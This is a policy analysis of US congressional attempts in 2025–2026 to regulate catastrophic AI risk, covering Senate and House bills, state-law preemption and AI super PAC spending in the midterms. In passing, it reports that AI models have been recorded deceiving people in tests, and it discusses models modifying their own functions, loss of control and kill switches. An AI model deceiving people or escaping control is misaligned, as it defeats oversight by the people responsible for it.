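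Majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat, had been close to proposing a different bill over the summer, but disagreements with Anthropic delayed it, according to Punchbowl's sources as relayed by Newsquawk. On 30 July, Klobuchar said she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

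*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said the bill was largely a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction. Coxon resigned in September, after the talks had begun, so his resignation cannot have started them, but it probably made them more urgent.

Under the draft's duty of care, developers would have had to design models to prevent catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a model, Stan explains, the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. These accounts suggest that the draft would have given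 the government more control over releases than S. 2938 would.

The negotiators never agreed on how far to go. One dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz described the talks more narrowly, as dealing with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz told them the committee could not take up a bill before the election and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

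Hawley announced another bill, which would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply when someone hacks with an AI agent. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Hawley's recklessness standard would be much harder for victims to meet.

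### Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the most restrictive proposal on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence existed and had issued safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get the department's final approval before releasing it to the public.

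The ban would also cover systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Researchers have already recorded AI models deceiving people in tests, so the ban could cover models that companies already sell, depending on how the department defined these signs.

Some people in the industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek one, but the domestic pause would not depend on it. Sanders argued that developers who admit they are losing control should not be allowed to make their products even more advanced. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the pair for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

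Sanders and Casar announced the bill without a Republican partner, which makes it very unlikely to pass the Senate. It could still help other champions by making compulsory testing look moderate by comparison, though there is no clear evidence that it has.

### Why none of the bills reached a vote

| Measure | Could the government stop a release? | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Yes, by refusing a licence | Published as a framework |
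| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 | No; it gave the US AI Safety Institute a legal basis | Committee approval |
| Romney group's bill, 2024 | Yes, if the model was too risky | Introduced |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Only if the developer did not cooperate | Referred to committee |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, 2026 | Yes, subject to a court challenge | Private negotiations |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Yes, by withholding approval | Unveiled |

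A committee chair decides which bills get a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. S. 2938 assigns testing to the Energy Department, but the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz has chaired since January 2025. Hawley isn't on that committee, but Blackburn is, and she chairs one of its subcommittees. When she cosponsored the bill, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) suggested that the sponsors might now have enough influence to get it considered, but warned that industry opposition could still stop it.

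Committee approval would not have been enough either. In July 2024, the committee, then run by Democrats, approved the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). Supporters then hoped to attach this and similar industry-backed AI bills to legislation that Congress had to pass. Cruz and a few other Republicans prevented this, according to Axios (2024). Cruz saw the bills as extending President Biden's approach to regulation.

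None of the measures in the table came to a vote, so the 60-vote rule has not directly defeated any of them. It probably influenced the majority leader, who has little reason to spend scarce floor time on a bill likely to fail. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so a bill that every Democrat supported still needed 13 Republicans.

Senators can bypass committee and the 60-vote rule by asking for unanimous consent, but a single objection then stops the bill. A Republican blocked an AI safety bill from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner this way (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to use the same route for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before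 the election.

A Senate bill would also need support from the House and the president. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act before the election, and Trump was calling the danger a hoax. Thune and Cruz therefore had less reason to make difficult concessions to Klobuchar.

Committee control best explains what happened to S. 2938, but it cannot explain the failure of the leaders' own draft, since Cruz and Thune controlled both the committee and the floor. Republican control also cannot explain why Schumer, as majority leader in 2023 and 2024, did not bring a frontier bill to a vote. Hawley and Blumenthal won hearings and publicity but had no law after three years, which fits the prediction about legislative allies without a friendly gatekeeper.

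### After the election

John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen on 19 November, asking that the next Democratic majority leader have a "day-one plan" for regulating AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted the plan to support outside evaluation and address cyber and biological risks, and he asked the party to consider banning recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats in the new Senate. With 56, they would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. He called the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election, with AI safety as one of the party's three priorities.

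Political mediation theory predicts that officials will make this kind of calculation. But promising a plan while running for leader is easier than finding four Republicans who will support it.

Hickenlooper suggested a select committee on AI, as Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already done (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). A new committee could give champions staff and a public platform, though existing committees rarely welcome a rival. A new chair at the Commerce Committee may matter more. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace Cruz. In October she published a framework that gives the federal government a role in testing AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). If she becomes chair, she can schedule the markup that Hawley and Blumenthal never got from Cruz.

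## House bills and the fight over overriding state laws

In the House of Representatives, the main proposals on catastrophic risk would impose federal safety duties on AI developers and, in exchange, stop states from enforcing their own laws. Neither part had passed on its own. Senators could not get a vote on testing or licensing, and supporters of preemption failed twice in 2025 to get Congress to override state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules.

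### Preemption without safety rules

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. Budget rules allowed the bill to pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. The House passed it 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

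The same budget rules exclude provisions that don't affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz tied the Senate's version to broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that made exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses, then abandoned it a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote to keep it. The margin exaggerates opposition to the idea, because Cruz voted with the majority once the provision was clearly lost.

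Republican leaders tried again that November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked into adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and President Trump publicly supported the idea. Scalise gave up in early December, saying the defence bill was not the best place for it.

Trump then signed his executive order on 11 December. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump instead told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and agencies to consider withholding some federal money. He also asked White House advisers to draft the preemption law that Congress had not passed. New York and Illinois still enacted their frontier AI laws.

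### Most opponents had other reasons

No state had enacted a frontier-model law when the Senate voted in July 2025, and the opponents were mostly defending other laws. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and preserve a Tennessee law against imitating musicians' voices. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress about harms such as deepfakes and spam calls. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, argued that states should be free to protect their citizens.

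Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed the attempt to override state laws through the defence bill, mainly because they distrusted large technology companies and wanted states to keep their powers. Of the five Republican opponents named here (Blackburn, Greene, Sanders, Hawley and DeSantis), only Greene came close to arguing from catastrophic risk, warning that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. AI safety groups also campaigned against the moratorium, but they were a small part of a large coalition.

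This coalition preserved the states' power to pass laws on frontier AI, but it cannot be relied on to defend those laws, because most of its members would get what they wanted from a bill that left child safety, consumer protection and artists' rights to the states. The House proposals of 2026 moved in that direction.

### The draft of June 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Two Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, and two Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, joined them in releasing it. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had co-chaired a House task force on AI with the Democrat Ted Lieu. In an accompanying article, Obernolte and Trahan called for national uniformity and argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both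 parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The 269-page draft also dealt with jobs, education, cybersecurity and research. Like the states' rules, its frontier rules would require published safety frameworks and incident reports. Licensed outside organisations would audit developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that this expanded on an audit requirement Illinois's legislature had recently passed.

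In exchange, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would still let states regulate how people use AI after its release. Both the override and the audit requirement, the strongest federal safeguard, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

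The override extended beyond laws on catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would also displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. The office described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish between federalized and preempted laws.

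The draft combined safety rules with preemption, which was meant to attract votes from both parties but also gave each a reason to oppose it. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Some conservatives also disliked it, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

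The safety groups liked some parts of the draft and disliked others. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it did not justify overriding the states. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". Days before the release, ARI had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

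In mediation theory, this counts as assertive action, but ARI directed it at one of the few House members writing a catastrophic-risk bill. Threatening an ally can improve a bill, but it can also discourage other members from writing one.

### Inside the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has its own duties plus all those of the tiers above it in the table.

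| Tier | Who is covered | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| **Large** | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
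| **Very large** | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The licensed organisation that does the continuous assessment must judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the company's staff use. No state law in force in 2026 required such an assessment.

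A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability and size into account. Read literally, this test could be very permissive. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce $100 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass easily. The outcome would depend heavily on how the Commerce Department's rules required assessors to count lives and treat the developer's own forecasts.

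A company that received a bad assessment would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix the problems, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. A bad assessment would not automatically lead to a fine, but a new under secretary for AI security could write rules that made corrections compulsory.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they had good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Unlike California's law, the bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. Developers would probably have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

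The commerce secretary could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, but the secretary could renew it with new findings. Companies could request a hearing and later challenge a final order in court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

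These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised bans, but if the commerce secretary refused to act, nobody else in the federal government could act on those grounds.

The bill has two weaknesses in how it decides who is covered. Like New York's amended law, it has a revenue test, here $50 million, which would exempt a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell from the large-developer duties. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them as training becomes more efficient.

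### A narrower but permanent override

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and assessments, and incident reporting. States could still enforce laws that apply to businesses generally, regulate how people use AI, protect children, and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York, and Illinois.

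This override is much narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date. It would apply almost entirely to the state laws that advocates of policy on catastrophic AI risk had won. California's rules on training data and watermarks would probably be better protected than under the June draft, but SB 53's safety frameworks would not.

States might keep some powers. California's whistleblower protections should remain in force, because whistleblowing is not one of the three areas and the bill, unlike the June draft, contains no such protections of its own. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. The clause doesn't clearly cover a state ban on releasing dangerous models. A court might also read the word "new" as exempting existing laws, although the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise.

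The override would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit. Assessments would start later still, because the government would first have to license someone to do them. In the meantime, states might be unable to enforce their own requirements for frameworks and audits. Congress could fix this by having the override and the federal requirements take effect on the same day.

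### A kill switch, a regulator and a select committee

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, took a different approach and proposed a bill on an AI "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous system. The idea is easier to explain to voters than a licensed assessment, but, as with SB 1047's shutdown duty, a developer can switch off only the copies it controls. A shutdown mechanism also doesn't settle who must use it or when. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders address that question but don't ensure that a shutdown will work technically, so the two approaches fit together fairly well.

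Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, proposed a federal regulator for AI. The FRONTIER Act would give much of a regulator's work to the new under secretary, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. An under secretary in an existing department can start quickly, but is easier for an administration to redirect than an independent agency. The Trump administration's renaming of the US AI Safety Institute shows how this can happen, though the testing continued.

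The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called for a select committee, a temporary committee that Congress creates for a particular subject. Its paper, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, proposed that the committee include members from both chambers and deal with the automation of AI research. The proposal did not come from House leaders, although senators had made similar suggestions.

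AI bills often fall under several committees, a problem that a select committee could help with. The FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. But select committees often have no power to send bills to the floor. Unless Congress gave it that power, the new committee could hold hearings and write recommendations, but the existing committees would still control the legislation.

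### Eleven bills and no floor vote

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the Science Committee approved an Obernolte bill that would give the government's testing centre, CAISI, a basis in law and authorise its funding. For the FRONTIER Act, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and referral to the two committees.

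House members began asking for a vote after AI company employees warned of extinction in September. On 16 September, Rep. Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led what Trahan's office called a bipartisan push for immediate action. A day later, Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation* that 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

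Johnson refused, saying Congress should resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). That phrase poorly describes most of the bills. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would regulate developers and allow temporary orders against particular models but would not halt the industry.

A shortage of time doesn't explain the decision well either. Wu (2026) reported in *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* that in early September Republicans were considering staying in Washington longer to finish the defence bill and other work, but not AI legislation. The House also found time that month to pass a bill on the electricity costs of data centres. The day before, St. George (2026) had reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation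 was expected soon. Voters see data-centre costs on their electricity bills, and voting on those costs did not put Republicans at odds with the president's view of AI risk.

McDaniel (2026) noted in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House then left early and did not plan to return until after the November elections. On 29 September, Johnson joined Trump and the AI executives at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he promised "steady hands" but no legislation, and praised the industry's own statement of principles.

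Johnson had several likely reasons to wait, though it is hard to know which mattered most. A vote would have divided Republicans over preemption, given Democrats a popular issue and put pressure on a president who preferred voluntary promises. The delay left Trahan and Obernolte without a vote. Members can force one against the Speaker's wishes if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but Republicans who signed would have been openly defying their leader weeks before an election.

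### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of preemption start from the reasonable premise that developers release the same model throughout the country and a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to his office. In 2026 the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois were still very similar, but the differences could grow quickly if California adopted minimum safety standards and New York limited the computing power that developers use.

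A better argument for federal rules is that the federal government can do things states can't do well. It has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, and can share the results of its tests with the military and intelligence agencies. A federal emergency order would also apply in every state at once.

These are good arguments for a federal law, but Congress could set a floor and let states add to it. Carson complained that the June draft would turn the floor into a ceiling, preventing states from responding to new dangers. States had passed the only American laws on frontier safety. A federal ceiling would also make one department responsible for nearly everything. If a future commerce secretary licensed lenient assessors, California could help enforce the federal rules but could not write stricter ones.

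A federal floor is safer for catastrophic-risk policy, but it gives companies much less reason to support a bill because they would still have to follow several sets of rules. Republicans who care mainly about uniformity would also gain little. People who want safety rules disagree largely about whether Congress would pass strong ones without also overriding state laws. By the end of 2026, nobody had shown that it would, or that a bill combining the two could pass.

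The July text of the FRONTIER Act was stronger than the state laws already in force on loss-of-control incidents, independent assessments and emergency powers. Its advantage was much less clear over the plans that Newsom's administration and New York legislators published that autumn. Those plans might never become law, but a permanent override would prevent states from passing many of their provisions.

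By early December the sponsors had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would no longer override stronger state laws, Hashim, Irwin and Ford found. Democrats had gained Senate seats in November, which probably made them less willing to accept preemption in exchange for safety rules, and the safety groups had opposed that trade throughout. The published accounts don't establish which of these changed the sponsors' minds.

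The revised bill has little time left, because it will lapse if it has not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027. Preemption is also likely to return in the next Congress. Cruz said in September that federal standards for advanced AI must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Trump's term runs until January 2029, so Democrats will need either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers to enact legislation before then.

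## Campaign money and the 2026 elections

Congress put off its frontier AI bills until after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. These were the first midterms in which super PACs devoted to AI spent heavily. Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a congressional primary in June. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat in November with help from a group that Anthropic partly funds.

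### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its affiliates include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

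Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted strict rules and reward friendly ones in both parties. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes much of Fairshake's power in Congress to legislators' fear of it. In mediation theory, such pressure is assertive action, though here wealthy donors applied it rather than a challenger doing so.

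Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It is run by Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and its Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. A related nonprofit, Public First Action, can also spend on campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

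Smaller groups also backed regulation. The Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, raised $11.7 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, funded a super PAC called You Can Push Back.

Leading the Future's threats helped its opponents raise money. Larsen said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, gave a similar reason in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), saying he did not want politicians to stay silent for fear of a rich and ruthless opponent.

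### Alex Bores in Manhattan

Bores ran in New York's 12th District, a wealthy part of Manhattan whose representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the Democratic primary on 23 June would in effect choose its next member. Leading the Future had accepted the weakened RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed, but it still called Bores's views extreme and made defeating him its first big project.

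Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge's analysis of federal election filings puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. That would leave about $13 million in support of Bores, so the $15 million may include some allied spending. By either count, AI groups spent more than one and a half times as much supporting Bores as opposing him.

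He finished second to Micah Lasher, another State Assembly member who had supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Before the vote, Carson had said, "We win either way" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

This makes the result poor evidence that voters punished Bores for regulating AI, since Lasher would have been an odd choice for voters who wanted to do that. The result doesn't show that $8 million in attacks beat Bores either, because he might have lost anyway in a crowded field. The money spent to help him may even have lost him votes, because it let rivals call him a pawn. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, told him at a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Nobody can separate these effects after a single election.

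The race shows the political risk a state legislator can take by writing a frontier AI bill. Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter others from writing such bills. Afterwards he was more positive, saying that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Both effects are plausible. The publicity and help Bores received might encourage a legislator in a safe seat, while his loss might deter one in a close race.

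The industry spent heavily on the primary, but the result was that one supporter of the RAISE Act replaced another. Sledge suggested that this one primary might have made the AI super PACs less visible. They spent far less on the general election.

### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener ran for the San Francisco congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up after almost four decades. California puts all candidates on one primary ballot, and the top two advance to the November election regardless of party. Wiener came first on 2 June and Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat on the city's Board of Supervisors, came second, according to ABC7's *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (2026). Pelosi, who had opposed Wiener's first AI bill in 2024, endorsed Chan.

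In October, Public First Action put another $3 million into supporting Wiener. That may have been more than Chan's whole campaign budget, excluding spending by outside groups, according to Zhou (2026), *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*.

Chan conceded the day after the election, when Wiener led by 55.5% to 44.5% with an estimated 57% of votes counted (Lopez, 2026, *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*). Chan expected the gap to narrow, and the Associated Press had not yet called the race. CBS News later projected that Wiener had won.

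The $3 million gift may not explain Wiener's victory. He had already led in June, four months before the gift, and had represented the city in the State Senate since 2016. He was at least as well known for housing laws as for AI. In his victory statement he promised to work on housing, health care and transit, and Lopez quotes nothing from it about AI.

In San Francisco, both candidates wanted to rein in AI but disagreed about how, according to *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026). Voters there did not get a clear choice on regulation either. AI did come up on doorsteps, since canvassers were learning how to answer voters' questions about it.

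The safest conclusion is that a champion can take money linked to an AI company, face criticism for it and still win, even against a candidate backed by the local party's most powerful figure. Bores's defeat shows that the same kind of money doesn't guarantee a win. Neither race put a champion of catastrophic-risk policy against a serious opponent of it.

### Adding up the money

Published totals for AI spending range from $48 million to $250 million, mostly because they cover different things. The highest, from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, includes cryptocurrency.

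| Total | Who spent it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **$250 million** (White) | Crypto and AI super PACs | The 2026 midterm campaign |
| **$79 million** (Stan, from White's tracker) | AI super PACs on every side | 68 House and Senate seats |
| **$50.7 million** (Sledge) | Leading the Future and Public First | Primaries only |
| **$48 million** (Curi) | AI safety groups and individual donors | Federal and other races, up to mid-October |

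The first two totals fit together. White attributes about $170 million to the crypto industry, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

Curi's figure is harder to combine with the others because it includes donations from individual AI researchers, which don't pass through a super PAC. It covers only those who favour regulation, but subtracting it from $79 million would give a misleading total for the industry's side.

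Leading the Future's bank balance is also a poor measure. It started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, according to Stan. But a super PAC can also spend on staff, state races and general advertising, and early totals often include money that has only been promised. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, Curi reported.

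Tracing the money is harder still because Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

On the available figures, the safety side was well funded. It outspent Leading the Future in the Bores race, and its $48 million is a large sum for a cause that had barely figured in the 2024 elections.

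### Wins, losses and safe seats

Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and about $10 million by the end of the campaign, mostly in safe seats.

Its largest spending on a competitive race was for the South Carolina Senate seat. Stan reported that two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham. A day earlier, White had reported nearly $4.1 million, and late filings may explain the difference. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

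Public First had mixed results. Its network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat to Democrat Manny Rutinel. It spent $263,000 in a primary to help Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who kept his Senate seat. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 to help Republican Rhett Marques win a primary. Marques lost in November to the sitting Democrat, Shomari Figures, even though legislators had redrawn the district to favour Republicans.

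A group's win rate depends heavily on which races it enters. Fairshake claimed a 92% success rate in 2026. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. According to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that supports regulation of AI and data centres, won all six of its races. We can't infer much about its influence from that record without knowing how close those races were.

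The national swing was also large enough to outweigh the effect of most of this spending. Democrats won both chambers. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that they took Republican Senate seats in North Carolina, South Carolina, Texas, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas and Maine. Republicans had held 53 seats, so seven losses would leave Democrats and their allies with 54. Alaska and Mississippi were still too close to call the next morning, so forecasts went as high as 56.

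NBC projected that Democrats would win at least 258 of the 435 House seats, which would be their highest total since 1993. Another early estimate went as high as 261. According to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), the Associated Press had reported only that more than two dozen districts had changed hands.

In a year like that, Republicans in close races usually lost. In Fortune's tally of the closest contests, most Republicans supported by either AI network were defeated. These losses are bad for Leading the Future's reputation, but they are weak evidence that its money backfired.

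### Did AI decide anyone's vote?

In a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite from the BBC, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. On its own, that figure suggests that AI swung the election.

But voters in the poll could name several major factors, and more of them chose government corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran than chose AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center for AI Safety and would have reason to welcome evidence that AI had swayed the election, concluded that its effect on the congressional results was unclear. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, went further, writing that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

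Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argued that AI played a larger role and that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Both views can be true if AI added to a general dislike of the people in charge but wasn't the main reason for it.

The poll also combined AI with data centres, and the rest of the evidence suggests that data centres explain much of the result. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A voter who was furious about a data centre may have no opinion on whether developers should test if their models can help someone make biological weapons. Champions of catastrophic-risk policy gained allies from this anger, but the 56% doesn't measure support for their bills.

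### Can an AI company fund its own regulators?

Leading the Future's main argument against Bores was about who was paying for his campaign. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Wiener's opponents made the same criticism of the $3 million from Public First Action. Leading the Future's charge is hypocritical, though not necessarily wrong, because its own large donors include OpenAI's president.

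Wiener published the outline of SB 1047 in September 2023, and the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, both before either super PAC network existed. These dates rule out the cruder of the two versions of the objection, that Anthropic bought the candidates' support for regulation. Wiener replied that the group backed him because he had written and passed an AI law before any other American legislator, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Newly Elected California Congressman Scott Wiener Vows Push* (2026).

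Carson denied that Public First was Anthropic's tool. He said it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic contributed $20 million, and described the contest as "two philosophical movements fighting it out". Sledge reported that Anthropic also stipulated that its donation could not be spent on elections. However, company money for research or lobbying frees other donors' money for campaigns.

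The more serious worry is that a member of Congress who owes part of a victory to one company's allies might later hesitate over a rule that would hurt that company, or might prefer rules it can afford and its rivals can't. The members' past records can't show whether this will happen. In 2024, Anthropic got several changes to SB 1047 through a letter to Wiener, not a donation, which suggests that an AI company can influence a champion without paying for a campaign.

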